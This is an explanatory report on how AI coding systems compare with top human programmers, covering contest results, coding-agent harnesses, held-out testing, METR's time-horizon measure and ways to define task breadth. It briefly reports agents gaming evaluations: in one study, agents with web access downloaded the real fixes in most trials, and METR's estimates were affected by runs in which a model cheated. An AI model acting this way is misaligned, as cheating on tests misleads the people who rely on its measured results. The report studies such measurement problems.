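# How AI coding ability compares with top human programmers in narrow and broad work

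## What is being compared: AI systems, top programmers and kinds of programming work

AI coding systems are computer programs that write, test and repair other programs. Each one contains a language model, trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Between 2022 and 2026 these systems went from middling results in programming contests to beating the best contestants in the world. Their record is weaker on everyday software work, where a programmer changes a large existing system for people who have only partly explained what they want. How much weaker depends on the work, which programmers the systems are compared with, and what counts as beating those programmers.

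### From AlphaCode to the 2026 finals

The early results are out of date, but they show how quickly AI systems improved. In a programming contest, entrants write short programs that solve stated problems, and a server runs each program on tests the entrants never see. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, entered their system in ten simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that hosts such events. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle. That performance placed it in the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months. The researchers suspected that stronger contestants enter more often, which would make the field in any one contest stronger than the membership as a whole. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the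 85th percentile on Codeforces, and that OpenAI's own o1-ioi reached only the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. OpenAI's later model o3 reached the 99.8th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests. In 2025 an OpenAI model came second in one division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Tokyo, and in July 2026 OpenAI's system beat the human finalists in both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

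### Coding agents and harnesses

AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and filtered them down to ten to submit. This method suits problems that fit on one page. For work in an existing codebase, developers now use coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a shell for running commands.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. Software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message. In a simple example from Anthropic's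 *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. In an evaluation, the agent then submits a version of its work for grading.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions, runs the tool calls, manages the attempts and submits the work. It also controls how much of a long session stays in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness can matter a great deal when that window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave one model 169 repair tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens (word fragments). The model completely solved 72 tasks with a harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the work stalled, compared with 43 with the plain version.

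Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that careful management of the context window helps less as the window grows, and that models skilled with the shell do as well with a shell alone as with a full set of tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard repair tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did simply repeating the run. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a lead of two or three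 points from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

### How held-out tests score code

Most results in this field rely on held-out tests, which are tests or workloads that the agent never sees and that determine its score. Evaluators hide them because a program that has to pass only visible tests can do so by storing the expected answers or by handling only those inputs.

Secrecy does not help if there are too few tests. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, between 30% and 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They cut this to 4% by generating extra tests. Agents must also be unable to look up the answer. When Liu and Han let agents use the web in early runs, the agents downloaded the real fix from the project's public page in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off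 web access.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the same idea for tasks where the aim is speed rather than a right answer. An agent can submit as many versions as it likes during a five-hour run, and each one gets a score on a development set of workloads. The agent then chooses one final version, and only that version is tested on the held-out set, which includes data the agent could not tune for.

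Automated tests check only what their writers thought to test, so code can pass them and still be unacceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, for reasons that included poor style, damage elsewhere in the code and failure to fix the problem. That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be different for newer ones.

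### Which humans?

"Top human programmers" can mean the best contestant in the world on the day, or a typical finalist, who is also one of the best in the world. Przemysław Dębiak won the 2025 AtCoder final, ahead of OpenAI's model and 11 other humans. The model therefore lost to the best human but beat the typical finalist.

Outside contests, researchers may recruit a panel of specialists and compare an agent with their average result or with their best, which is a harder standard. Or they may test whether an agent can outperform existing code, which in effect compares it with the programmer who wrote that code. For changes to a working system, the natural standard is a maintainer, who knows why the unusual parts of the code are there and which shortcuts colleagues will reject. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses tasks of this sort, in which experienced engineers request changes to codebases they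 know, and a change that should never be merged scores zero. A skilled outsider can be just as good a programmer and still need several times as long for the same repair because they must first learn the code, so an agent that beats the outsider may still be well behind the maintainer.

The existing-code comparison differs from the others because it uses a human reference rather than a human baseline. A human baseline is the result of people who attempted the same task under stated conditions. A human reference is existing code whose author never worked under the test's conditions. In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues delete a published paper's main contribution from its code, ask an agent to write a replacement, and keep the deleted code as the reference. The agent has a five-hour limit, which the paper's authors did not have. They may have had months, or may have stopped tuning once the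 code was good enough to support the paper's claims. An agent that beats their code has shown that the code could be better, but the benchmark has no data on whether the authors could beat the agent if they tried again.

The usefulness of a human baseline depends on the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Many reports give less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and language, and found that 49 gave a human baseline but only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Although that is a different field, leaving out the time limit would also make a programming baseline hard to interpret, because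 programmers can do more in a week than in an hour.

Conditions can also favour the humans. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, declined to interpret its own study as a contest between AI agents and humans, because the agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it.

### Four meanings of "outperforms"

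Even when it is clear which programmers an AI system is being compared with and under what conditions, "outperform" can mean four things. The system might get a better result in the same time, reach an equal result sooner, reach an equal result for less money, or succeed on more tasks.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A company runs ten jobs every night. One takes 55 minutes and the other nine take 5 minutes each, for a total of 100 minutes. An engineer who costs $100 an hour and a coding agent each get eight hours to shorten the batch. The agent makes many attempts in parallel. Within the first hour, it cuts eight of the short jobs to 2 minutes each, at a cost of $900 in computing charges, and then finds no more improvements. The engineer works only on the long job and after seven hours replaces it with a version that takes 15 minutes, but makes no further gain in the last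 hour.

| Sense of "outperforms" | Measure | Engineer | Agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better result in equal time | Length of the batch after eight hours | 60 minutes | 76 minutes | Engineer |
| Equal result sooner | Time taken to get the batch under 80 minutes | 7 hours | 1 hour | Agent |
| Equal result for less money | Cost of getting it under 80 minutes | $700 | $900 | Engineer |
| Success on more tasks | Jobs that now run at least twice as fast | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Agent |

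Either side could truthfully claim a win, and real results can be ambiguous in the same way. At the 2026 AtCoder final, the AI scored higher than the humans on the optimisation problem in equal time. Dębiak guessed afterwards that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict. The AI's lead can therefore be described as a better score in the same time or, by his estimate, as the same score in less time. The ranking of AI systems can also change with the budget. In FrontierCS 2, Claude Opus 5.5 leads at the largest budgets per run, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest, though its lead depends on how one prices its use.

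### Narrow and broad work

Two tasks show the range of programming work. The first is a Codeforces problem called Backspace, which Li and colleagues print in full. It gives two strings, s and t. A typist types s letter by letter but may press Backspace instead of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t and NO otherwise. The problem statement specifies the input format and the maximum string length, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

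The solution is to compare s and t from the end. If their last letters match, the program moves back one letter in both. If they differ, it drops two letters from s: the one the typist replaced with Backspace, and the one before it, which that keystroke deleted. The answer is YES if every letter of t has a match. AlphaCode's solution takes about 25 lines of Python. The problem statement fully specifies the task, and hidden tests determine whether the program is correct.

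In the other job, a manager gives an engineer a one-sentence request to make a service faster, such as the one that answers searches on a shop's website. The engineer has to find out whether "faster" means the typical search or the slowest ones, at quiet times or on the busiest day of the year, and whether results may be a minute out of date if that saves work. The delay may come from the database or from another team's service. The search results must not otherwise change, because other programs depend on them. A colleague then has to accept the new code, and may object if the speedup makes the system harder to maintain.

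Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most real programming is closer to work in which goals shift along the way, people step in partway, and unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) capture only a narrow part of what makes the result right. Researchers can include some of this in a benchmark. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), agents try to speed up whole systems made of many small services, where the researchers have inserted known bad patterns. This tests the search through a large system, but leaves out the doubt over whether there is anything to find and the discussion of what "faster" should mean.

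Backspace and the slow service differ in how much code the programmer may change, how many kinds of knowledge the job requires and how much of the goal is unwritten. A narrow task can be harder than a broad one. The 2026 AtCoder final included two fully stated problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, while fixing a slow service sometimes requires only adding a missing database index.

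## How the breadth of a coding task can be defined and measured

"Broad" can describe three properties of programming work, each of which can occur without the others. Scope is how much of a software system the programmer can or must decide and change in a single task. Openness is how much a task's request leaves unstated about what counts as good work. Variety is how many different kinds of task, language and technical field a collection of tasks, such as a benchmark or a job, contains.

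Translating a large program into another language while keeping every output unchanged is wide in scope but leaves almost nothing open. Rewording an error message so that fewer customers phone the help desk may change only one line of code, but the request leaves most of the goal open. A contest made up entirely of short, fully specified problems can still draw on geometry, probability and graph theory.

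### Measuring scope

The easiest way to measure scope is to count lines of code or files. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) compare task sizes in benchmarks similar to their own, *FrontierRefactor*, in which agents speed up existing code. Tasks have 10 to 100 lines in KernelBench, which uses short routines for graphics processors, and more than 10,000 in the benchmark with the largest tasks.

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much the programmer has to decide. Renaming a function that 400 files use takes one decision and a search-and-replace. Adding a missing database index takes one line, but discovering that it is missing may mean tracing a request through several services. The line count also depends on the solution, so an evaluator learns it only after someone has done the work.

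Another measure is how much of the interface is fixed. An interface is the set of functions, commands and outputs through which other code uses a component. A programmer who must keep a function's name, inputs and outputs can redesign only what is inside it, while one who must keep only the whole program's commands and output files can redesign nearly everything. Wang and colleagues sort their tasks into four sizes by what they call the observable contract, and a task of 3,500 lines could fall into either of the two largest. This measure captures how much a programmer may change, but not how much the job requires changing. An agent that is free to redesign a whole repository might get all the speed it needs by changing one function.

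### Measuring variety

One way to measure the variety of a collection of tasks is to count its languages, technical fields or types of task, but a count doesn't show how evenly the tasks are spread. A benchmark with 91 tasks in Python and one in each of nine other languages would cover ten languages, but two tasks picked at random would both be in Python about 83% of the time. The effective number of languages accounts for this. It is one divided by the chance that two random tasks share a language, which gives about 1.2 for this benchmark and would give 10 if the tasks were spread evenly. Ecologists use the same calculation for the species in a habitat.

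Neither number reflects how different the languages or fields are. Python and Ruby have much in common, while programming a graphics processor requires a different way of thinking about memory. Two fields may also differ more for one AI system than for another. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their overall level would predict. The comparison is with other models, so it does not show which field is easier for people.

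### Measuring openness

Openness can be measured as the share of grading criteria that the request does not mention. Suppose that the request for a faster shop search also asks for unchanged results, and that reviewers apply ten criteria. Two are speed and unchanged results. The other eight, such as whether the slowest searches improved, whether the code is easy to maintain, and whether it comes with tests, are not in the request, so its openness is 80%. This calculation requires a written list of criteria, or rubric, which experienced engineers have drawn up for some benchmarks.

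The percentage counts every omitted criterion equally. If every other file in the project has tests, a competent engineer will know to add tests even if the request doesn't mention them. But another omitted criterion may be impossible to guess and may decide whether the colleagues accept the work. The measure also leaves out any criteria the graders forgot to write down, and it does not show disagreement of the kind METR found among maintainers.

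### Difficulty and length

Difficulty is how likely a given programmer or AI system is to fail at a task, even with plenty of time. Length is how long a skilled person takes to finish it. Both often rise with breadth, so the three are easy to confuse. But tuning a single routine is narrow work that can take an engineer a week, and deciding whether two services should share a database can take ten minutes even though it affects a whole system.

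One-hour contest problems and month-long projects differ in breadth, difficulty and length, so if an AI system does worse on the projects, any of the three could be the cause. A cleaner test would use tasks that the same engineers finish in about four hours, and give some agents the full list of criteria and others a one-sentence request. Any difference in the results would then come only from how much the request leaves open.

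### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale for what coding agents can do uses length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon: the time that people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
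2. It runs the agent six times on each task and records which runs succeed.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.
4. It finds the length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

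The fitted curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, each doubling of length halves the odds of success. A model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be two hours.

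The latest estimate of the time horizon is about a working week. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the working-week estimate for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing the news site The Information, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the horizon. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

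Estimates for tasks this long are imprecise. METR's previous task set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on that set was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate can also depend heavily on how reviewers treat runs in which the model cheats, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

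The working time is how long a task takes skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average and are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, so a maintainer might finish the same week of work much sooner. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the horizon lengths themselves.

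### Why length is not breadth

METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. It wants the steps of a long task to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where every fix exposes another fault. Such a task can still be narrow. METR deliberately limited how open-ended the tasks in its 228-task set are by making them self-contained, well specified and scorable by software. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found different time horizons in other fields, and expects that horizons for all economically valuable work would span several orders of magnitude.

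Even within the set, task length leaves much of the variation in AI success unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at one stage. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Tasks in the two groups are similar in length, so something else must separate them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

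The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The November 2026 update included some open-ended work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, so models that can finish a week of checkable work failed at this task. They are improving at it, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to support a trend line.

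*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of model ability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, it is hard to explain a gap that large by timing errors alone.

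### Earlier definitions of breadth

Researchers have mostly discussed breadth in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind placed AI systems on a grid of performance against generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

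*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines the upper levels of AI performance by comparison with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow system.

Generality has only two values on this grid. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, "narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A single contest problem is narrow by this definition, and a senior engineer's whole job could arguably be narrow too. The same paper adds a "broad" column between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also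 objected to the two-way split, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. This still leaves little room for distinctions within programming, because the scale has to cover all mental work.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a given scope of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. "Scope" here means a set of tasks, so it is closer to variety than to how much of a software system one task covers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's complaint that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. If Chollet is right, an AI system could do well on 20 types of programming task because its developers trained it on each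 of them, and then fail on the next type. To measure how far an ability extends, evaluators need to include types of task that the developers did not prepare for.

The "superhuman coder" is a programming-specific definition from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. The definition requires a lot of variety within AI research, because the agents must cover every researcher's area of expertise. It limits openness by excluding the choice of which experiments to run.

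The group has since adopted a somewhat weaker milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it describes as "full automation of coding". This wording drops the speed multiple and the comparison with the best engineer. An AI system could meet it by being good enough at everything a project's programmers do, without being exceptional at any of it.

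### The crossover point

These definitions describe levels that an AI system might reach. To find where a system's lead over people ends, one can compare it with the same named human standard on steadily broader work. The crossover point (not an established term) is the breadth at which the system stops winning more than half of these comparisons.

To find the breadth at which an AI system falls behind a human standard, an evaluator would build a nested series of task sets, each containing everything in the previous set plus something new. The smallest might hold only contest problems. The next would add repairs to single functions, the one after that would add changes across a whole codebase, and so on. The evaluator would compare the same system with the same human standard, under the same conditions, at every step. A system may well fall behind the world's best programmer at an earlier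 step than it falls behind a typical professional. Adding new types of task measures variety. To measure openness, an evaluator would need a different series, in which the same requests leave out more and more of the criteria.

The answer also depends on how one combines results within a set. Suppose that an AI system wins 90% of comparisons in eight types of task and 10% in two others. If all ten types count equally, its average is 74%, which is still comfortably ahead. Under a worst-case definition, which requires it to win most comparisons in every type, it stops being ahead as soon as the evaluator adds the ninth type. The average would not fall to 50% until the set included eight losing types, for 16 in total. But if the evaluator weights the original ten types by an employer's programming hours, and the two losing types take up half of those hours, the average is already 50%.

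Published measures of general ability differ in how they combine results from different areas. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests models in ten cognitive domains and combines the results into one percentage. GPT-5 scores 57%, even though current models are severely weak at storing long-term memories. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system in each family of abilities by its lowest result across that family's groups of tests. The system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family.

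Worst-case definitions are sensitive to chance. If a system would win 60% of comparisons in each of ten types of work over the long run, and it is tested with 20 comparisons per type, it has about a 24% chance of winning ten or fewer in a given type and about a 94% chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. A worst-case test would therefore usually show a crossover that does not exist. Dividing the work into finer types makes the problem worse, because each type then has fewer comparisons.

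The average suits an employer who can send each task to the AI system or the engineer, whichever does it better, or who cares only about total output. The worst case matters more to someone who plans to hand over the whole job to the AI system.

### How requirements compound

A broad task usually has more requirements than a narrow one, and an agent may have to meet all of them to pass. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 90% of the time, and failing one does not affect its chance of failing another. It would then pass a task with six requirements 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and a task with twenty requirements 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

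Failures to meet a task's requirements are rarely independent. For example, an agent that misunderstands a database is likely to break several things at once. Suppose that 80% of requests involve familiar technology, where the agent meets each requirement 99% of the time, and 20% involve unfamiliar technology, where it meets each one 54% of the time. Its overall rate per requirement is still 90%, but its failures cluster in the unfamiliar tasks, so it passes far more of the tasks with many requirements than it would if failures were independent. Failures can also be negatively correlated. A change that makes code faster may make it harder to maintain, so meeting one requirement raises the chance of failing another.

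| Number of requirements | Failures overlap as little as possible | Independent failures | Failures cluster in unfamiliar tasks | Failures always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 76% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 65% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one task, and in real data the successes cluster. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded three times out of three on about 4% of tasks and at least once on about 72%. The actual figures were 16.7% and 51.7%, because it solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

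Compounding affects people as well, so a low pass rate on a broad task does not show that an AI system has lost its lead. If an engineer meets each requirement 90% of the time, an agent meets each one 95% of the time and all failures are independent, the agent passes 36% of tasks with twenty requirements, about three times the engineer's 12%. But if the engineer's failures cluster as in the table, the engineer passes 65%, far more than the agent, despite being less likely to meet each requirement.

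Adding requirements of a different kind can also reverse the lead. Suppose an agent meets each stated requirement 98% of the time and each unstated one 80% of the time, while an engineer meets them 95% and 90% of the time, again with independent failures. On a task with ten stated requirements, the agent passes 82% of the time and the engineer 60%. If the task also has three unstated requirements, the engineer passes 44% of the time and the agent 42%.

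## The AtCoder World Tour Finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites its highest-ranked players to Tokyo each year for the World Tour Finals. The contest problems are close to the narrowest work on which anyone has compared AI systems with the best human programmers, since each requires a single, fully specified program.

The finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, players get several problems with exact answers, and a program earns points only if it gives the right answer within a time limit on every test. In the heuristic division, they get a single problem for which nobody knows the best possible answer, and a program scores more the better its answers are. (A heuristic is a method that tends to find good answers without guaranteeing the best one.)

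### One problem in two formats

Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. The goal is to divide the jobs between them so that all the work finishes as early as possible. The best answer is 6 hours, with the two long jobs on one machine and the three short ones on the other.

In an algorithm contest, the same problem might have 1,000 jobs of up to 100 hours each and ask for the earliest possible finishing time. A program can't try every way to divide the jobs, because there are more than 10³⁰⁰. Instead, it can record which total hours are possible for the first machine, without recording which jobs make up each total. If a total of 5 hours was possible before, a new 3-hour job makes 8 possible too. No total can exceed 100,000 hours, so 1,000 jobs require about 100 million simple steps, which a fast program finishes in about a second. A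 program earns no points if its answer to any test is wrong, even by one hour.

If the workshop has 20 machines of different speeds, and some jobs can't start until others have finished, there are too many possibilities to record. A programmer then has to settle for a good plan, which is what a heuristic contest rewards. The usual method is local search, in which the program starts with any valid plan, makes a small random change and keeps it if the plan improves.

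In the five-job example, the program might begin with everything on the first machine, which takes 12 hours. Moving a 3-hour job to the second machine cuts the finishing time to 9 hours, and then moving a 2-hour job cuts it to 7. The first machine now has jobs of 3, 2 and 2 hours, and the second has jobs of 3 and 2. Moving any single job from here would leave the finishing time at 7 hours or increase it, so the program never reaches the 6-hour plan.

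A common remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse plan. If a change makes the plan worse by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it runs. Moving the first machine's 3-hour job to the second machine raises the finishing time from 7 hours to 8, so d is 1. The program accepts this change 37% of the time when T is 1, and less than 1% of the time when T has fallen to 0.2. If it accepts the change, it can then move a 2-hour job from the second machine to the first and reach 6 hours.

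The programmer could also add a type of change that swaps a job on one machine for a job on the other. Swapping the first machine's 3-hour job for the second machine's 2-hour job cuts the time from 7 hours to 6 in one step. Much of the skill in heuristic contests lies in inventing such changes and making them quick to evaluate, so that the program can try a great many before its time runs out.

Real problems are much larger. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) describes one from an earlier AtCoder contest, in which players had to choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan the shortest delivery route, with roughly 10²⁰⁰ possible answers. Players often use annealing for only part of a solution. In a problem about steering many robots over a grid, nikaj, in *Single Controller Multiple Robots*, devised a zigzag path for every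 robot to follow and used annealing to choose starting points from which the robots would together cover the whole grid.

### The 2025 final

OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division on 16 July 2025, against twelve human finalists. The problem was titled "Group Commands and Wall Planning", according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) describes it as guiding robots across a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. Contestants had ten hours and could submit as many programs as they liked, at least five minutes apart.

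Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points. OpenAI's model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model led for most of the day. It lost the lead, caught up and then fell behind again at the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

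Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher than the model's, but the points scale is specific to that one problem, so the percentage doesn't measure how much better he was at programming. His lead was small enough that the model might well have beaten him on a different problem. The model's lead over the other eleven finalists also comes from a single problem.

OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year, which had five problems in five hours, because its models weren't good enough, according to Understanding AI. A likely reason is that making many attempts is less useful there than in the heuristic division. A mediocre heuristic program still earns points, and the model can use its score to check whether the next change helped. In an algorithm problem, a program built on the wrong idea usually earns nothing, and the server's verdict gives little hint of the right one.

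### The 2026 heuristic final

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem they thought would suit humans. Observers might also have expected the extra time to help humans, because Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that builds agents for such contests, found in 2025 that its agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones.

OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors". Understanding AI found the margin hard to quantify. The clearest indication is Dębiak's rough guess that humans would have needed at least a few more days to catch up.

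Dębiak, the previous year's champion, was commenting as a spectator. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026) profiles the finalists, who placed 2nd to 13th in the company's ranking, and he is not among them. The system therefore beat twelve of the best heuristic programmers in the world, but neither Dębiak nor the top-ranked player took part. The system's lead was worth days of human work, so it is unlikely that either would have changed the result.

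### The 2026 algorithm final

The algorithm final took place the next day, with twelve different finalists and a seven-hour limit. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total. OpenAI's system solved all five. The best human, a Chinese player with the handle tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

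No human solved problem C or E. A score of 4,300 requires solving A, B and one of the two 2,500-point problems, so tour1st must have solved D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Not solved |

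These problems were hard even for this event. Dębiak considered problems D and E unusually difficult by AtCoder's standards, and said that the company's onsite algorithm problems generally take a lot of thought but relatively little code. Before the contest, one finalist had stated a goal of reaching "a positive score". Two hours in, no human had solved more than one problem.

Different problems were hard for the system and for the humans. The system solved A, B and C quickly, but none of the twelve humans solved C in seven hours. The system solved D after several failed attempts, and at least one human also solved it. Some of the humans may have skipped C to work on D, which was worth 1,000 points more, so their results don't prove that C was harder. But the system's lead over tour1st came from C and E, not from solving the same problems faster.

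The human with the highest score, tour1st, was rated fifth among the twelve finalists, at 3,381, according to AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026). The top-rated finalist, at 3,797, was the Belarusian tourist, a different person with a similar handle. One contest does not reliably rank players this close in ability. The system's lead was much larger than these differences, since it nearly doubled the best human score.

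Borys Minaiev, a former world champion of the ICPC (a university programming contest) who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the broadcast. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness that let the model use more computing power during the contest. It had no internet access. In tests on earlier contests, it had typically solved every problem in under an hour. Minaiev had expected it to solve every problem again, but said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen.

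Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. An OpenAI system had by then already solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, so a perfect result in one elite contest did not mean OpenAI's systems could solve the hardest problems in another.

### ALE-Agent

Sakana AI beat a field of humans in a live heuristic contest before OpenAI did. Its ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online event with 804 human entrants, on 14 December 2025.

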